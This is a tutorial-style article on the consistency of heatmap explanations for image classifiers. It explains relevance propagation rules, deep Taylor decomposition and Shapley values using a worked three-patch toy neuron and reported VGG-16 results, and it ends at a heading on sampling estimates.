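# Consistency of Heatmap-Based Explanations of Image Classifiers

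## What a heatmap is and what consistency can mean

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat", "lighthouse" or "pneumonia". Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which pass the picture through many layers of simple arithmetic with millions of coefficients learned in training. Nobody can tell from those coefficients why the network made a particular decision. A heatmap is an attempt to explain the decision. It is an array in the shape of the picture, with a number for each pixel or group of pixels that represents that part's share in the classifier's score. Laid over an X-ray in colour, it is supposed to show a doctor whether the classifier based the answer "pneumonia" on the lungs or on another part of the image.

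Researchers generally want heatmaps to be consistent, but they use the word for at least four different properties, and a heatmap can have one and lack another. Telling these properties apart requires a basic understanding of what a classifier computes and what a heatmap adds to it.

### From pixels to a score

The classifier receives a digital picture as a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel, with three numbers per pixel for a colour photograph. VGG-16, an older network used in many studies of heatmaps, takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 pixels. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer below and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. This function is often the rectifier, or ReLU, which keeps positive sums and changes negative ones to zero.

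The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, which can take any value, positive or negative. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) describes such an output as the amount of evidence for or against a class. The classifier then picks the class with the largest logit or, if only one class is being considered, checks whether its logit exceeds a threshold.

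Many classifiers also convert the logits into probabilities, which are positive numbers that add up to one. The usual conversion, softmax, raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. Logits of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "fox" become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The choice between logit and probability can change a heatmap substantially. Suppose that a dog in the corner of the photograph raises the dog logit from 1 to 3 and leaves the cat logit at 2. The probability of "cat" then falls from 0.67 to 0.26, although the evidence for a cat is unchanged. A heatmap of the cat logit should give the dog no share, while a heatmap of the cat probability should give it a large negative one. Both would be right, because they divide up different numbers. The number that a heatmap divides up is its target score, and a heatmap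 is hard to interpret if this score isn't stated. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) therefore includes the target score in the first item of its reporting checklist.

### Reading a heatmap

An attribution method is the procedure that produces a heatmap. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) write it as a function Φ(f, x) that takes a classifier f, reduced to the one score under study, and a picture x, and returns one number per feature. Φ also has settings that someone must choose, such as which picture counts as "nothing there", because a feature's share of the score is always measured relative to some starting point. Sarpong and Commey trace many of the differences between methods to such choices and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

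A feature may be a single pixel, but one pixel among fifty thousand rarely matters alone, so many methods group neighbouring pixels into patches, also called superpixels, and treat each patch as one feature. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes how LIME, a widely used method, does this. LIME turns each superpixel on or off. When a superpixel is on, it keeps its original content, and when it is off, LIME replaces its content with the average of the neighbouring pixels. LIME then works out how the score depends on which superpixels are on. Its heatmap has one number per superpixel, so it is coarser than a pixel map and not directly comparable with one.

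The sign of each number in a heatmap shows whether that part of the input raised or lowered the target score. By a common convention, red marks a positive share and blue a negative one. Samek and colleagues give an example about concrete, in which their network predicted that a certain mix would have low compressive strength. Low cement content and the young age of the sample counted towards that prediction, and a large quantity of blast furnace slag counted against it. In the same way, a blue region in a heatmap for "cat" lowered the cat score. Such a region affected the result, but it need not show another animal.

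Much of this can be lost when the numbers are turned into an image. Software often displays absolute values, so red and blue regions both appear as important. It may also rescale each map to its own maximum, so that a region that contributed 0.1 in one image looks as bright as a region that contributed 10 in another. Clipping and smoothing also change how a map looks. Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020) add in *Explainable Deep Learning* that practitioners can read the same heatmap differently, especially when they do not know which method produced it.

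Another common mistake is to read a heatmap as an account of the object in the picture rather than of the classifier's score. Suppose a network has learned to recognise pneumonia from a metal marker that one hospital places in the corner of its X-rays. A correct heatmap for this network would highlight the marker and leave the lungs blank, which would look absurd to a radiologist. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, stresses that a strange-looking explanation may come from a flawed classifier or a flawed attribution method, and that one cannot tell which by looking. Even if a patch raised the score for a disease, that is no evidence that the tissue in it causes the disease or matters medically. Sarpong and Commey report finding this kind of mistake in published applied papers.

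A toy classifier small enough to work out by hand will carry the arithmetic from here on. Its pictures have only three patches, with brightness x1, x2 and x3, and its score for the one class of interest is

max(0, x1 + x2 - x3).

This classifier is a single ReLU neuron with weights 1, 1 and -1. The picture to explain has three patches with brightness (2, 1, 1), so the weighted sum, and therefore the score, is 2 + 1 - 1 = 2. Light in the first two patches counts for the class and light in the third counts against it, but the score cannot fall below zero. The effect of one patch can therefore depend on the others. If the first two patches are black, the score is already zero and light in the third cannot lower it. A heatmap for this picture consists of three numbers, and the attribution method has to divide the score of 2 among them.

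### Four senses of consistency

The notation Φ(f, x) helps to keep the senses of "consistent" apart, because each of them changes a different part of it.

In the plainest sense, consistency means that Φ stays the same from picture to picture, with the same method, settings, target score and rule for choosing the pictures. "Even application" is a clearer name for it. A study that explains the logit for its cat pictures and the probability for its dog pictures breaks this rule, even if both sets of maps are good. Sarpong and Commey state a matching principle for comparisons between methods, that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share their underlying choices. Nauta and colleagues use "consistency" more narrowly, to mean that identical inputs receive identical explanations. In practice, this depends on how deterministic a method is. A method that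 relies on random sampling can return two different maps for one picture, even with the same settings.

Consistency can also mean agreement between methods, where the classifier and the picture stay fixed and Φ changes. For example, two unrelated methods might both give the cat's ears the highest numbers. *EEG-Xplain* (2026), a framework for networks that analyse recordings of brain activity, measures "cross-method consistency" by ranking the recording channels by importance under each method and averaging the rank correlation over all pairs of methods. It treats a high value as a sign that the conclusions do not depend on the choice of method. *EXCODER* (2026), on time-series classifiers, also treats agreement as a reason for more confidence, but adds that disagreement is not necessarily bad. Neither work is about images, but the idea applies to them unchanged.

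A third use of "consistency" concerns stability, where the method stays fixed and the picture or the classifier changes a little. If rotating a mammogram by a few degrees does not change the diagnosis, a stable heatmap matches the original once it is rotated back. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration call this property consistency in *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) and recommend checking it first. Nauta and colleagues call it continuity and use "consistency" for a different test.

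Consistency can also mean how similar the heatmaps for a picture remain when the network changes. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) made ten pruned variants of each network design it studied, each with part of the network removed, and correlated the variants' heatmaps for the same picture. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that the result of such a test depends as much on the attribution method as on the network.

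The remaining sense is a mathematical property that Lundberg and Lee named "consistency". Explanations based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing up a total, have this property. It applies to two classifiers given the same picture. If a patch contributes at least as much in the second classifier as in the first, whatever the other patches are doing, its number must not be lower in the second. For example, if engineers altered a cat classifier so that the ears counted for more in every combination with other patches, the ears' number could not fall. The property does not concern whether two pictures of cats get similar maps or whether two methods agree, though a reader who sees Shapley values called "the consistent method" can easily think it does.

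Each of the four kinds of consistency guarantees little, as a deliberately useless method shows. The method returns the same map, such as a red disc in the middle of the frame, for every picture and every classifier. It passes the test of even application because it treats all pictures alike. It is also perfectly stable. Yeh and colleagues measure instability by the largest change in the map as the picture varies within a small radius, and for the disc this change is zero. They point out that the best possible explanation by this measure is a "vacuous constant explanation". The disc may even agree fairly well with serious methods, since photographers tend to put their subject in the centre. It also satisfies Lundberg and Lee's property, which only forbids scores from decreasing, because its scores never change.

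Lundberg and Lee exclude such a map through a separate requirement, local accuracy, under which the numbers plus a base value must add up to the score. The disc fails this requirement for the toy classifier. The picture (2, 1, 1) scores 2 and the picture (1, 1, 1) scores 1, and the same three numbers plus a fixed base value cannot add up to both scores.

Stability can even be a fault. Suppose engineers retrain the pneumonia classifier on X-rays without the metal marker, and it now relies on the lungs. A heatmap that still highlights the corner is stable but has lost faithfulness, the degree to which a heatmap reflects what changes the classifier's score. A common way to steady heatmaps is to average a picture's map with the maps of slightly altered copies. Yeh and colleagues found that averaging in moderation can make maps both steadier and more faithful. But according to *What Makes a Good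 Explanation?* (2022), averaging can also reduce faithfulness drastically, so a good stability score doesn't show whether a heatmap is faithful.

Disagreement between heatmaps does not always mean that one of them is wrong. Sarpong and Commey give an example with two features, both equal to 1, and a score that is their product. If both features are 0 at the starting point, neither raises the score without the other, so each receives half of it. If the first feature is 1 at the starting point and the second is 0, the second receives the whole score. The attributions (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1) are both correct for the same input and score because they measure the change from different starting points.

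Comparing a heatmap with the real object does not show for certain whether the heatmap is accurate either. Lago and colleagues tested two heatmap methods on 150 synthetic mammograms, half with a lesion in a known place, and concluded that a method can be consistent and still match the lesion's location less well. But a highlight beside the lesion might mean that the heatmap is poor or that the network relied on something next to the lesion.

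A researcher may have heatmaps that all highlight the lungs, barely change when she rotates the X-rays, and look much the same under a second method. Her claim that "the network recognises pneumonia by the lungs" could still be false. This raises the question of when a set of heatmaps supports a claim about how a classifier decides.

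## How relevance propagation makes a heatmap

Two methods can both divide up all of a classifier's score among the pixels and still disagree about a patch, so it matters how each method calculates its numbers. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score at the network's output and passes it back, layer by layer, to the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* and called the quantity passed back "relevance".

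### Passing the score back

LRP begins with an ordinary forward pass, in which the network classifies the picture and the software stores every neuron's activation (the number the neuron outputs). The target score then becomes the relevance of the output neuron. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) uses the logit, the value before softmax, as this score. The choice of score matters here, as it did for the cat and the dog. For a photograph of a car and a locomotive, Samek and colleagues found that the locomotive's relevance was positive for the "passenger car" logit but negative for the logarithm of that class's odds.

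Next, LRP divides the output neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it. Each neuron's contribution to the weighted sum is its activation times the weight of the connection, and the basic version of LRP divides the relevance in proportion to these contributions. LRP repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels. If a neuron feeds several others, its relevance is the sum of the amounts it receives from them. In an example by Bach and colleagues, input 3 feeds hidden neurons 5 and 6, so its relevance is the amount from neuron 5 plus the amount from neuron 6.

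Every neuron passes on all the relevance it receives, so the total in each layer equals the score. Researchers call this property conservation, and Samek and colleagues compare it to Kirchhoff's law for electrical circuits, under which the current into a junction equals the current out.

The toy classifier has only one neuron, so relevance propagation takes a single step. For the picture (2, 1, 1), the three contributions are 2, 1 and -1, which add up to the score of 2. Sharing the score in proportion to these contributions gives the heatmap (2, 1, -1).

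Bach and colleagues show with a counterexample that conservation alone does not make a heatmap meaningful. If a rule shares the score according to the size of each contribution and ignores its sign, the toy heatmap becomes (1, 0.5, 0.5). This also adds up to 2, but the third patch gets a positive value even though its light lowers the score. They therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that many procedures for sharing the score can satisfy.

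LRP is fast because it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. Samek and colleagues produced about 204 LRP heatmaps per second for VGG-16, compared with 2.4 for a method that covers one patch of the image at a time and reruns the network for each patch. However, LRP needs access to the network's layers and a suitable sharing rule for each kind of layer.

### The sharing rules

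Most of the common rules differ only in how a neuron divides its relevance R among its inputs. Let zj be the contribution of input j, and let Z be the sum of all the contributions. Let zj⁺ be zj if zj is positive and zero otherwise, and let zj⁻ be the absolute value of zj if zj is negative and zero otherwise. P and N are the sums of zj⁺ and zj⁻ over all the inputs. The table gives each rule and its heatmap for the toy picture.

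| Rule | Amount sent to input j | Toy heatmap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | R × zj / Z | (2, 1, -1) | 2 |
| LRP-epsilon, with ε = 1 | R × zj / (Z + ε) | (1.33, 0.67, -0.67) | 1.33 |
| LRP-gamma, with γ = 1 | R × (zj + γzj⁺) / (Z + γP) | (1.6, 0.8, -0.4) | 2 |
| LRP-z+ | R × zj⁺ / P | (1.33, 0.67, 0) | 2 |
| LRP-alpha-beta, with α = 2, β = 1 | R × (αzj⁺ / P - βzj⁻ / N) | (2.67, 1.33, -2) | 2 |

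LRP-0 is the proportional rule from above. Its ratios become huge when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because Z is then close to zero. For the picture (2, 1, 2.9), the score is only 0.1, but the heatmap is (2, 1, -2.9).

LRP-epsilon avoids this by adding ε to the denominator Z. ε has the same sign as Z, so the denominator always moves away from zero. The rule multiplies everything that a neuron passes on by Z / (Z + ε), which shrinks relevance most where contributions nearly cancel. Most of the remaining relevance has therefore come through strongly active neurons. Some relevance is lost on the way, a third of it in the toy example.

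LRP-gamma gives extra weight to positive contributions. With γ = 0 it is the same as LRP-0, and as γ grows it approaches LRP-z+, which ignores negative contributions. Under LRP-z+, a positive score produces a map with no negative values, so the map cannot show evidence against the class. LRP-alpha-beta treats positive and negative contributions separately and lets the user set their weights, provided that α - β = 1. With α = 2 and β = 1, the positive contributions together receive twice the neuron's relevance, and the negative ones together receive minus one times it.

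Four of the five toy heatmaps add up to 2 but give the third patch different values (-1, -0.4, 0 and -2), so conservation is not enough to choose between them. Blacking out the third patch raises the score from 2 to 3, which matches the -1 from LRP-0. The other two LRP-0 values also match the effect of blacking out their patches, but all three match only because no removal pushes the weighted sum below zero. In a network with millions of neurons, many switch on or off when part of the picture changes, and LRP-0 then tends to do badly.

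### LRP-0 and the gradient

The weakness of LRP-0 comes from its close relation to the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. On networks of ReLU units, LRP-0 assigns each pixel its brightness times its gradient value, a method known as gradient times input.

This happens because a neuron's weighted sum cancels when LRP-0 shares out its relevance. A neuron's relevance can be written as its activation times some factor c. If a ReLU neuron is active, its activation equals its weighted sum Z, so its relevance is Zc. LRP-0 divides this relevance by Z when sharing it among the inputs, so each input receives its own activation times the weight times c. The input's own factor is therefore the weight times each neuron's c, summed over the active neurons that the input feeds. This is the chain rule that software uses to compute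 gradients. In the toy example, the gradient is (1, 1, -1), and multiplying it by the picture (2, 1, 1) gives (2, 1, -1) again.

*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) proves the same equality for networks that also contain max-pooling units. Such a unit passes on only its largest input. The equality still holds because the gradient and LRP-0 both send everything back to that input.

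LRP-0 therefore inherits the noise of the gradient. Samek and colleagues fed VGG-16 successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell and found that the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself. The toy classifier shows how this can happen. For the picture (2, 1, 2.99), the score is 0.01 and the LRP-0 heatmap is (2, 1, -2.99). If the third patch brightens slightly, to 3.01, the neuron switches off. The score falls by only 0.01, to zero, but the whole heatmap becomes zero. The LRP-z+ heatmap is about (0.007, 0.003, 0) before the switch and zero after it, so it shrinks to zero along with the score.

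LRP-gamma smooths the map in a similar way. In the gradient, a ReLU neuron acts as an on/off switch. Samek and colleagues show that LRP-gamma replaces this switch with the neuron's activation divided by the boosted sum Z + γP. This ratio falls gradually to zero as the neuron approaches the point where it turns off.

### Different rules in different layers

Because the rules have different strengths, practitioners often combine them in one network. Samek and colleagues consider LRP-gamma well suited to the lower convolutional layers and LRP-0 or LRP-epsilon well suited to other layers. Convolutional layers apply the same small filters all over the picture. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* describes one such combination for classifiers of tissue images, with LRP-epsilon (ε = 1) in the fully connected classification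 layer and LRP-alpha-beta in the convolutional layers below.

Keeping the signs of contributions makes sense near the output, because all classes use the same hidden neurons and differ only in the weights of the last layer. A neuron that supports "cat" may therefore count against "dog", and a rule that discards negative contributions near the output loses the evidence against a class. In lower layers, relevance passes through many sums whose terms partly cancel, so a rule that favours positive contributions gives a steadier map.

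"We used LRP" is an incomplete description of a method. Two teams could apply LRP to the same network and picture, start from the same logit, and get maps in which the same region has opposite signs. To compare the maps, a reader would need to know which rule and parameters each team used for every layer.

### What the biases take

Most neurons in real networks also have a bias, a constant that the neuron adds to its weighted sum. Suppose the toy neuron has a bias of 1. The picture (2, 1, 1) now scores 3, of which the patches contribute 2, 1 and -1, and the bias contributes 1. LRP-0 still gives the patches (2, 1, -1), which add up to 2 instead of 3 because the other 1 belongs to the bias.

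Methods differ in how they handle the bias. The formulas that Ayyar and colleagues give include the bias in the denominator but pass nothing back to it, so its share of the relevance is missing from the heatmap. Gibaru and Nyiri treat each bias as an extra input with its own relevance, which preserves the total and makes the loss visible. Bach and colleagues, in a simple linear example, spread the bias evenly over the inputs. This would change the toy heatmap to (2.33, 1.33, -0.67), which adds up to 3 but credits each patch with a third of a constant that doesn't depend on the image.

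How much relevance the bias receives also depends on the rule. LRP-z+ divides the score of 3 among the positive contributions 2, 1 and 1, so the bias gets 0.75 instead of 1. In a deep network with thousands of biases, these differences can become very large.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Deep Taylor decomposition gives a mathematical justification for some of these rules. It uses a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function around a chosen point by its value there plus a term for each input. Each term is the slope for that input multiplied by the input's distance from its value at the chosen point. If the function is zero at that point, called the root point, the input terms add up to the whole score, apart from approximation error.

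This is difficult to apply to a whole network because a suitable root point is hard to find. Samek and colleagues warn that the search can end at an adversarial example, a picture that looks the same as the original but gets a drastically different score. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) therefore proposes a small expansion for each neuron instead of one large one.

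For the toy neuron, a root point is another three-patch picture whose weighted sum is zero. Each patch receives its weight times the difference between its brightness in the original picture and at the root. Using the black picture (0, 0, 0) as the root gives (2, 1, -1), the same map as LRP-0. The root (0.4, 0.2, 0.6) gives (1.6, 0.8, -0.4), the map of LRP-gamma with γ = 1. Samek and colleagues show that, in general, LRP-gamma amounts to a search for the nearest root along a line on which the inputs with positive weights shrink faster than the others.

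The root points also explain why the maps differ on the third patch. LRP-z+ corresponds to the root (0.67, 0.33, 1), where the third patch is as bright as in the original, so it gets zero relevance. Reproducing the map of LRP-alpha-beta with α = 2 and β = 1 would require the root (-0.67, -0.33, -1), a picture darker than black. That map still adds up to the score, but it amounts to a comparison with a picture that cannot exist.

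The justification is limited even where the root points are sensible. A hidden neuron's relevance depends in a complicated way on everything above it, so deep Taylor decomposition usually replaces this dependence with a simple model, the neuron's activation times a constant, and expands that model instead. It can also use a different root point for every neuron. Although each step has a clear reference, the finished heatmap of a deep network therefore does not compare the picture with any single alternative.

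### One problem with different references

Gibaru and Nyiri also derive the rules as solutions of a single optimisation problem. They treat relevance as a flow along the connections of the network. A flow is admissible if the output receives the full score and every hidden neuron passes on all the relevance it receives. They then choose a reference, which is a number for each connection taken from the forward pass, and measure how far the flow at each neuron departs from the reference's proportions. The measure is relative entropy, which for two sets of proportions p and q is the sum of p × log(p / q) and is zero only if they are identical. A further condition requires the flow to have the same signs as the reference.

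For a given reference, exactly one admissible flow has a total departure of zero. Changing only the reference produces different LRP rules. The flow is LRP-0 if the reference consists of the contributions themselves, LRP-z+ if it contains only the positive contributions, and LRP-alpha-beta if it is a weighted mixture of the positive and negative contributions.

This account is tidier than a list of formulas, but it does not determine which rule to use. The minimum is always zero, so the optimisation involves no trade-off between aims, and the solution shares relevance in the proportions of the chosen reference. Gibaru and Nyiri say that their theorem neither selects a reference nor guarantees a faithful map.

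The derivation shows that LRP-alpha-beta implicitly assumes every neuron has both positive and negative contributions. The toy picture (2, 1, 0) has a score of 3 and no negative contribution. Software usually drops the undefined term and keeps the factor α = 2, which gives (4, 2, 0), a total of 6. Gibaru and Nyiri fix the rule by distributing exactly the neuron's relevance in such cases, which gives (2, 1, 0).

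The weights can also vary from neuron to neuron. In one version, α is the neuron's activation divided by the largest activation in its layer. A share α of the neuron's relevance goes to the positive contributions, and the rest goes to the negative contributions with a plus sign. If α were 0.6 in the toy example, the map would be (0.8, 0.4, 0.8). The third patch would get as much positive relevance as the first, even though its light lowers the score. A red region in such a map affects the score but does not necessarily support the class.

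### How the rules compare on VGG-16

Gibaru and Nyiri tested the rules on 200 photographs from Imagenette, a small set of everyday pictures in ten classes, and explained the logit of VGG-16's predicted class. To measure faithfulness, they blurred each picture patch by patch, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse, and took the area between the two score curves. A larger area means a more faithful map. In a separate test on 40 photographs, they added noise far too weak to see and measured how much each map changed.

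| Rule | Share of score left to biases | Negative share of map | Faithfulness | Change under tiny noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 92% | 50% | 0.053 | 1.5% |
| LRP-z+ | 16% | 0% | 0.431 | 0.06% |
| LRP-alpha-beta (α = 2, β = 1, repaired) | 32% | 20% | 0.431 | 0.073% |
| Weights set by activation | 10% | 0% | 0.419 | 0.11% |
| Random map | – | – | -0.001 | – |

LRP-0 assigns 92% of the score to the biases. Its map still contains positive and negative values, but they alternate from pixel to pixel and nearly cancel. This cancellation also helps explain LRP-0's poor faithfulness, because the test sums the relevance within each patch of 16 by 16 pixels before ranking the patches. The result therefore shows that LRP-0 is poor at identifying which patches matter, but it is weaker evidence about single pixels.

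The noise test fits the explanation that involves neurons switching on and off. The noise changed the score by a median of 0.000005, but it switched 176 of the network's 13.6 million ReLU units and changed which input was largest in 2,785 max-pooling windows. The LRP-0 map changed by a median of 1.5%, while the other three changed by 0.06 to 0.11%. A 1.5% change would be hard to see in a printed heatmap, so this result is evidence about the mechanism more than a practical problem. Under any of the rules, the heatmap can change suddenly when a different input becomes the largest in a max-pooling window. If two inputs are tied for largest, the slightest change can move all the relevance from one to the other.

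With the steadier rules, the maps for two different classes, such as "cat" and "dog", can highlight almost the same pixels in the same order. On 50 further photographs, Gibaru and Nyiri compared each map for the predicted class with the map for the second-place class, ranking the pixels by the size of their relevance and correlating the two rankings. The correlation was 0.76 for LRP-0 and 1.00 to two decimals for every other rule. With these other rules, the choice of class enters only in the last layer, and the layers below spread the relevance in much the same way for any class. A map that looks faithful may therefore explain poorly why the network chose one class over another. Testing whether such maps even depend on what the network learned requires separate controls.

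Gibaru and Nyiri also propose a new rule, Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation, which fits the flow to the reference on every connection of the network at once. It reached a faithfulness of 0.329 and took 22 seconds per picture, compared with 0.16 seconds for LRP-z+. It can also produce different maps for two networks that compute exactly the same scores. For example, multiplying a hidden neuron's output by 9 and dividing its outgoing weights by 9 leaves every score unchanged. In a small example with a score of 5, LRP-z+ sends 4 units through one neuron both before and after such a change, while the new rule sends 3.33 before and 4.29 after.

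LRP assigns relevance to hidden neurons as well as pixels, so it can also show which parts of the network a region acts through. On 200 photographs of cats and dogs, LRP-z+ gave the head about 2.5 times as much relevance per pixel as the body. In the last convolutional layer, half of the head's relevance passed through 24 of the 512 channels (groups of neurons that share a filter). The head and the body shared only 3 of their top ten channels. Gibaru and Nyiri caution that these figures describe how relevance flows under one rule and do not test the channels' causal role. Of the 581 photographs they examined, they kept only the 200 that showed a whole head and a clearly visible body, so the result may not hold for close-ups.

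### Transformers and other newer networks

LRP suits VGG-16 because that network consists almost entirely of weighted sums, ReLU units and max-pooling. Transformers, which now handle many image tasks, contain other parts. They often use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that lets small negative values through. They also use layer normalisation, which rescales a group of activations by their mean and spread, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Their most distinctive part is attention, which lets each image patch draw information from all the others.

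Gibaru and Nyiri tested LRP on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network that has all of these parts except attention. They passed relevance through GELU units in the same way as through ReLU units, and treated a residual connection as a sum of two contributions. In layer normalisation, they held the measured spread constant, which turns the step into a weighted sum that the usual rules can handle. As a result, the map ignores the picture's influence on the spread.

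The rules gave quite different results there, which shows that a rule that works well on one type of network may not work well on another. LRP-z+ lost a median of 45% of the score because it shares relevance in proportion to positive contributions, and both contributions to a residual sum can be negative. After a repair like the one for LRP-alpha-beta, it conserved the score and reached a faithfulness of 0.216. LRP-0, which had been close to random on VGG-16, also reached 0.216 and no longer resembled gradient times input. LRP-alpha-beta with α = 2 and β = 1, which had tied for best on VGG-16, inflated the positive and negative relevance to a combined size of 21 times the score. The version with weights set by activation had the highest faithfulness, at 0.249.

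Attention is harder to handle because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the picture: the contents of the patches and the weights used to average them. One option is to hold the attention weights constant, as with the spread in layer normalisation. Attention then becomes an ordinary weighted sum, and LRP can share relevance among the patches whose content attention passed on. But the resulting map doesn't show why the network attended to those patches. If a metal marker on an X-ray directs attention to the lungs without adding any content, the lungs get the relevance and the marker gets none. Another option is to assign relevance to pairs of inputs. Samek and colleagues describe one such method, BiLRP, for networks that measure how similar two pictures are. It shows which parts of one picture combined with which parts of the other, so it produces links between regions instead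 of a heatmap.

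## How Shapley values make a heatmap

A method based on Shapley values hides patches of the picture, reruns the classifier and records how the score changes. Unlike LRP, it needs no access to the network's layers. The effect of one patch usually depends on which other patches are visible, so the method averages that effect over every possible selection of the others.

### The formula

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953 as a way for a group of players to share what they earn together. In a heatmap, the players are the n patches of the picture and the earnings are the target score. Let S be any selection of patches, s the number of patches in it, and v(S) the classifier's score when only those patches are visible. The Shapley value of patch i is

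φi = Σ [s! (n - s - 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) - v(S)],

where the sum runs over every selection S that leaves out patch i, including the empty one. S ∪ {i} is the same selection with patch i added, so the second bracket is the change in score when patch i appears. The first bracket is the weight of that change. The exclamation mark stands for the product of all whole numbers up to the given one, so 3! is 6, and 0! counts as 1.

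*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives an equivalent description that makes the weights easier to understand. If we reveal the patches one at a time in a random order, the Shapley value of patch i is the average change in the score when patch i appears, taken over all orders. The weight of S is the share of orders in which exactly the patches in S come before patch i.

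The toy classifier, max(0, x1 + x2 - x3), takes three patches, so there are eight possible selections. The table gives the classifier's score for each selection from the picture (2, 1, 1), first with absent patches set to brightness 0 and then with them set to brightness 1.

| Visible patches | Score, absent patches at 0 | Score, absent patches at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
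| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 2 | 2 |

When absent patches are set to 0, the first patch adds 2 to the classifier's score if no other patch is visible, 2 if only the second is, 1 if only the third is, and 2 if both are. Weighting these four cases by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 gives the first patch a Shapley value of 1.83. The same calculation gives 0.83 for the second patch and -0.67 for the third, so the heatmap is (1.83, 0.83, -0.67). Before rounding, these values add up to 2.

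The Shapley map differs from the LRP-0 map, (2, 1, -1), because it averages over all six possible orders of adding the patches, while LRP-0 uses only the complete image. Four orders produce exactly the changes (2, 1, -1). The other two begin with the third patch. The score is zero at that point and cannot fall, so adding the third patch leaves it unchanged, and the next patch adds one less than it otherwise would.

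### What the axioms guarantee

Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency means the numbers add up to the score of the complete picture minus the score of the empty one. Symmetry means two patches get equal numbers if they add the same amount to every selection that contains neither of them. Under the null player axiom, a patch that never changes the score gets zero. Linearity means the map for a weighted sum of two scores is the same weighted sum of their maps. For example, the map for "cat logit minus dog logit" is the cat map minus the dog map. Maps for probabilities can't be computed from logit maps in this way, because softmax is not a weighted sum of logits.

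Lundberg and Lee, who introduced the SHAP family of methods, reach the same formula from a different set of conditions: local accuracy, consistency and a minor requirement that a feature already missing from the input gets zero. In symbols, their consistency property, which game theorists know as monotonicity, is that if two classifiers have the scores v and v′ for the same picture and

v′(S ∪ {i}) - v′(S) ≥ v(S ∪ {i}) - v(S)

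for every selection S without patch i, then φi(v′) ≥ φi(v).

For example, suppose engineers remove the ReLU from the toy neuron, so that its score can fall below zero. The first patch now adds 2 to the score of every selection, which is always at least as much as before, and its Shapley value rises from 1.83 to 2. The third patch now lowers the score by 1 even when it appears first, and its value falls from -0.67 to -1.

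The property doesn't cover comparisons between different pictures. In the picture (2, 1, 3), the first patch is as bright as before and the classifier is the same, but the patch's Shapley value falls from 1.83 to 1 because the brighter third patch cancels more of what the others add. The property also doesn't cover changes to the settings, such as the rule that turns a selection of patches into an input for the classifier. Someone has to choose that rule, and Lundberg and Lee state their theorem for a given choice.

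### One formula, many Shapley values

With absent patches at brightness 1, the scores are those in the table's second column, and the Shapley values are (1, 0, 0). The second and third patches already have brightness 1, so hiding them changes nothing. The values add up to the full picture's score minus the empty picture's score, which is now 2 - 1 = 1. Both (1.83, 0.83, -0.67) and (1, 0, 0) are exact Shapley values for the same classifier and picture, and they differ only because of the brightness chosen for absent patches.

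The formula is still unique, because the axioms fix how to share out a given v, but v itself depends on a choice of what replaces an absent patch. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that because this choice is open, the uniqueness result is meaningless as a reason to prefer one particular "Shapley" method. They compare three versions in detail. One uses a fixed baseline, as in both toy calculations. Another draws the baseline at random and averages the resulting maps. If the all-0 and all-1 baselines are equally likely, this gives (1.42, 0.42, -0.33) for the toy picture.

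In the remaining version, which Lundberg and Lee used to define SHAP values, v(S) is the average score over all inputs that match the given one on the features in S. Absent patches then take values that fit the visible ones, which seems more realistic. But the null player axiom now applies to v rather than to the classifier. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with two features, x and y, and a score of y². In the case to explain, which is extremely rare, both features are 5. In all other cases x is 1, while y is 1 or 2 equally often, so the average score is about 2.5. If x is 5, y must be 5 too, so learning x raises the expected score to 25. Each feature therefore receives about 11.25, although the score does not depend on x.

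The same thing happened with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients, and the model ignored seven of the ten features. The version with matching inputs gave non-zero values to all seven ignored features, while the fixed baseline gave them zero. In a heatmap, sky could receive a share of the "aeroplane" score only because sky and aeroplanes occur together, even if the network ignores sky.

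The function v also depends on the target score and on how the image is divided into patches. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) uses the logarithm of the class probability as the target score, so its values are not comparable with those for a logit. If the second and third toy patches are merged, the exact Shapley values with absent patches set to 0 are 2 for the first patch and 0 for the merged one. The merged patch looks irrelevant because one part of it raises the score and the other lowers it.

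### Estimating the values by sampling

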